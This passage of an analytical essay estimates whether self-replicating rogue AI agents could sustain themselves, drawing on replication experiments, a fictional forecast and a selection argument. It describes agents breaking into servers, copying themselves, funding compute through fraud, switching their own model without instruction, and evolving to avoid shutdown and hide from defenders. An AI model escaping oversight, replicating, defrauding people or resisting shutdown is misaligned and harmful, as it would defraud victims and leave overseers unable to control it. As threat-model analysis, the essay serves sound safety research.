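Agents that break into computers pay no rent, and the projected number of copies is much larger. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a public simulator that Palisade built from the times and success rates in its experiments. With an unlimited supply of targets, the simulated Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit. To reach it, the agents would have to find at least 13,000 data-centre processors on badly defended servers within those twelve hours. That is more than twice as many processors as the fraud money would rent at $3 an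 hour.

Household devices are far more plentiful. In the Anthropic study that included the television boxes, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* compares the threat with Kimwolf, a 2025 botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices. A replicator that started on one device and doubled every three days would reach that size in about nine weeks if it never ran short of targets.

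But 1.8 million devices is much less computing power than it sounds. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's 15 television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of a word on average, so a 150-word email would take more than eight minutes. All the Kimwolf devices, organised into groups of 15 running at that speed, would produce about 47,000 tokens a second. The model on the boxes needs roughly 8 billion calculations per token, and an H100 can do nearly a thousand trillion calculations a second, so eight H100s running at 5% of their capacity would match the entire botnet. The boxes could run a smaller model faster, but it would be less capable.

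Anthropic's replication test also does not show that such a population could grow. GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it ran on a separate server throughout because the devices could not hold it, and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them instead. No other open-weight model in the study completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so the installed copies probably could not have made more, and the growth would almost certainly have stopped if the server had.

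### Large numbers and ordinary crime

Replication could become decisive if a very large number of agents committed crimes that people already commit. There is enough money in these crimes. Losses in the ten costliest categories that IC3 lists for 2025 add up to about $18.3 billion, including $8.6 billion from investment fraud. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, victims already reported losing nearly $893 million to AI-enabled fraud in 2025, in 22,364 complaints averaging about $40,000 each. The true total may be higher, since many victims would not know that AI was involved.

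These figures come from crimes committed by people. The 5% share is an assumption, and to reach it agents would have to find the victims, win their trust, receive the money and launder it without human help. A fraudster usually needs a bank account, and no model passed RepliBench's identity check. If agents took $150 million a year, that would equal about a sixth of the AI-enabled fraud that victims reported in 2025.

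The estimate that implies the agents could afford the hardware also suggests that the harm would be modest. The $150 million they would take is less than 1% of the $18.3 billion, and if it came out of human fraudsters' share, victims as a whole might lose no more than before. A population of agents living by fraud would have to grow far larger, or do things much more harmful than fraud, before most people noticed a difference.

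The Rogue Replication Timeline, an independent offshoot of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which, in mid-2026, somebody publishes a model capable enough to replicate on its own. About 100,000 rogue agents are running by November, and about a million in early 2027. Most of them (70%) only earn money, often for the people who launched them. Another 20% carry out cyberwarfare with state resources, 7% have miscellaneous aims, and 3% try to do harm. That 3% would be about 3,000 agents in November, attacking targets that human criminals mostly leave alone, such as disaster relief.

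This is the strongest argument that numbers matter, because a destructive minority could hide among a large population of agents that only earn enough to keep running. But a large population would be hard to fund. If each agent used one H100 at $3 an hour, 100,000 agents would cost $2.6 billion a year, close to all the losses the FBI recorded from business email compromise. A million would cost $26 billion, more than the losses in the top ten categories combined. The scenario also allows for legal work, state money and stolen hardware, and batching would lower the cost per agent. Its author still thought that agents at roughly human level would need too much computing power to exceed a few million. As of October 2026, no such population was publicly known.

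### Competition and falling returns

Fraud also gets harder as more agents attempt it. The easiest victims lose their money first, companies start phoning to confirm unusual payments, and banks learn to recognise the pattern. Suppose that each doubling of the agents' hardware raises their total income by only 50%. If they earn $60,000 a year per H100 with 1,000 H100s, they would earn $45,000 per H100 with 2,000, about $34,000 with 4,000, and about $25,000 with 8,000. An H100 at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year, so growth would stop at roughly 7,300 H100s. At $4.50 an hour, it would stop at about 2,750.

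The starting figures are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. When returns fall gradually, a moderate rise in rent can eliminate most of the agents. Segerie also expected the number of agents to level off, though the $1 an hour in his example is now about a third of the market price.

Rising rents for processors give some support to the argument that legitimate businesses would outbid rogue agents. When even old processors become more expensive to rent, legitimate users must expect to get more value from them. A rogue agent with the same model can do the same work, so high rents alone don't exclude it. But it has to pay extra for false identities and intermediaries, and it loses everything in an account whenever somebody closes it. A company with the same model avoids these costs and can get lower prices by signing a long contract.

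Human criminals with AI tools would in some respects be tougher competition for an agent than legitimate companies, and they already have bank accounts and accomplices. An agent can work around the clock and isn't deterred by prison. These advantages would help most with frauds that require long correspondence with many people at once, although a gang that uses AI can automate much of that correspondence too.

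Agents that steal all their computing power and want no money escape this competition, and are limited instead by the supply of vulnerable machines.

### Improvement through self-modification

A small population could still become dangerous if its members improved faster than defenders could respond. The Rogue Replication Timeline limits its early rogue agents to fine-tuning themselves and writing better scaffolds, and the hardware figures suggest that this limit is realistic. A training run that took a developer three months on all of Colossus 2 would take about 30 years on the 5,700 H100s, even if the agents could link processors in dozens of hidden locations as efficiently as a single data centre can. The run would also leave them no hardware to earn money with.

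Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that effort, and rewriting a scaffold takes even less. Both can make a model noticeably better at a particular job, such as writing convincing invoices or finding one kind of security flaw. Researchers have not shown that an agent outside human control can keep building on such improvements until it catches up with models from developers that have thousands of times more computing power.

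Agents could improve without paying for training by switching to a newer model that somebody else has trained. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the testing lab Irregular saw an agent change its own underlying model. This bears on Ngo's argument that an escaped model would be outdated within months. If an agent can move to a better open-weight model whenever a developer publishes one, it will lag the frontier only as much as open-weight models do.

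However, switching could stop the agent from replicating, because the new model comes with its own training and might refuse to commit fraud or not try to replicate. Only the scaffold and any notes would carry over from the old agent, so they would have to be enough to get each new model to continue. The agent would also depend on developers continuing to publish strong models, and governments could restrict this if rogue agents were using the models.

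Like a worm, an agent that commits fraud may not need to match frontier models, because its emails only have to get past a spam filter, a tired accountant and a bank's checks. But email companies and banks can adopt newer models for their filters and checks, so an agent that never improved would probably earn less each year.

### Selection among copies

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie argues that selection could improve the copies even if none of them tries to improve. If copies differ, some will avoid shutdown longer or earn more than others, and these will leave more successors. After enough generations, their descendants will make up most of the population. He stresses that selection acts on goals as well as abilities, because a copy that tries to keep running has an advantage over one that is indifferent. As an example of what might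 emerge, he mentions a simulation of evolution in which playing dead was a way to avoid elimination. He expects selection, over time, to push the survivors towards a full takeover.

A small difference in growth rate can change which copies are most common. Suppose 1% of copies have an edited scaffold that lets their numbers grow by 30% a day, while the rest grow by 26%. If nothing else changes, the edited copies make up half the population after about 147 days. This kind of shift can also happen in a population of constant size, because better copies can replace worse ones.

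But selection needs differences that pass from one copy to the next, and ordinary copying of the weights and scaffold produces none. Differences would have to come from fine-tuning, edited instructions, accumulated notes or a change of model. Instructions are easy to edit, and new copies could inherit useful edits immediately. Useful changes to the weights are harder to make, because a random change to billions of numbers is much more likely to damage a model than to help it. They usually take deliberate training and testing, which require scarce hardware.

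No published replication experiment has tested selection of this kind. Guan and colleagues measured how far their adaptive worm spread but not whether better variants displaced worse ones. Segerie's claim that the process ends in a takeover is an extrapolation from evolution in general.

It is also uncertain which traits selection would favour. Agents that do cheap bookkeeping might well outlast those that commit serious crimes. Segerie replies that any self-sustaining population eventually competes with people for energy and space, even if its members are harmless at first. That may be true of a population that keeps growing, but one that levels off at a few thousand processors would use about as much electricity as a small town.

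Defenders would also influence which agents survive. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, governments go after the most harmful agents first, which is partly why only 3% of the population is destructive. If governments instead removed the agents that were easiest to find, those best at hiding would remain, whatever their goals.
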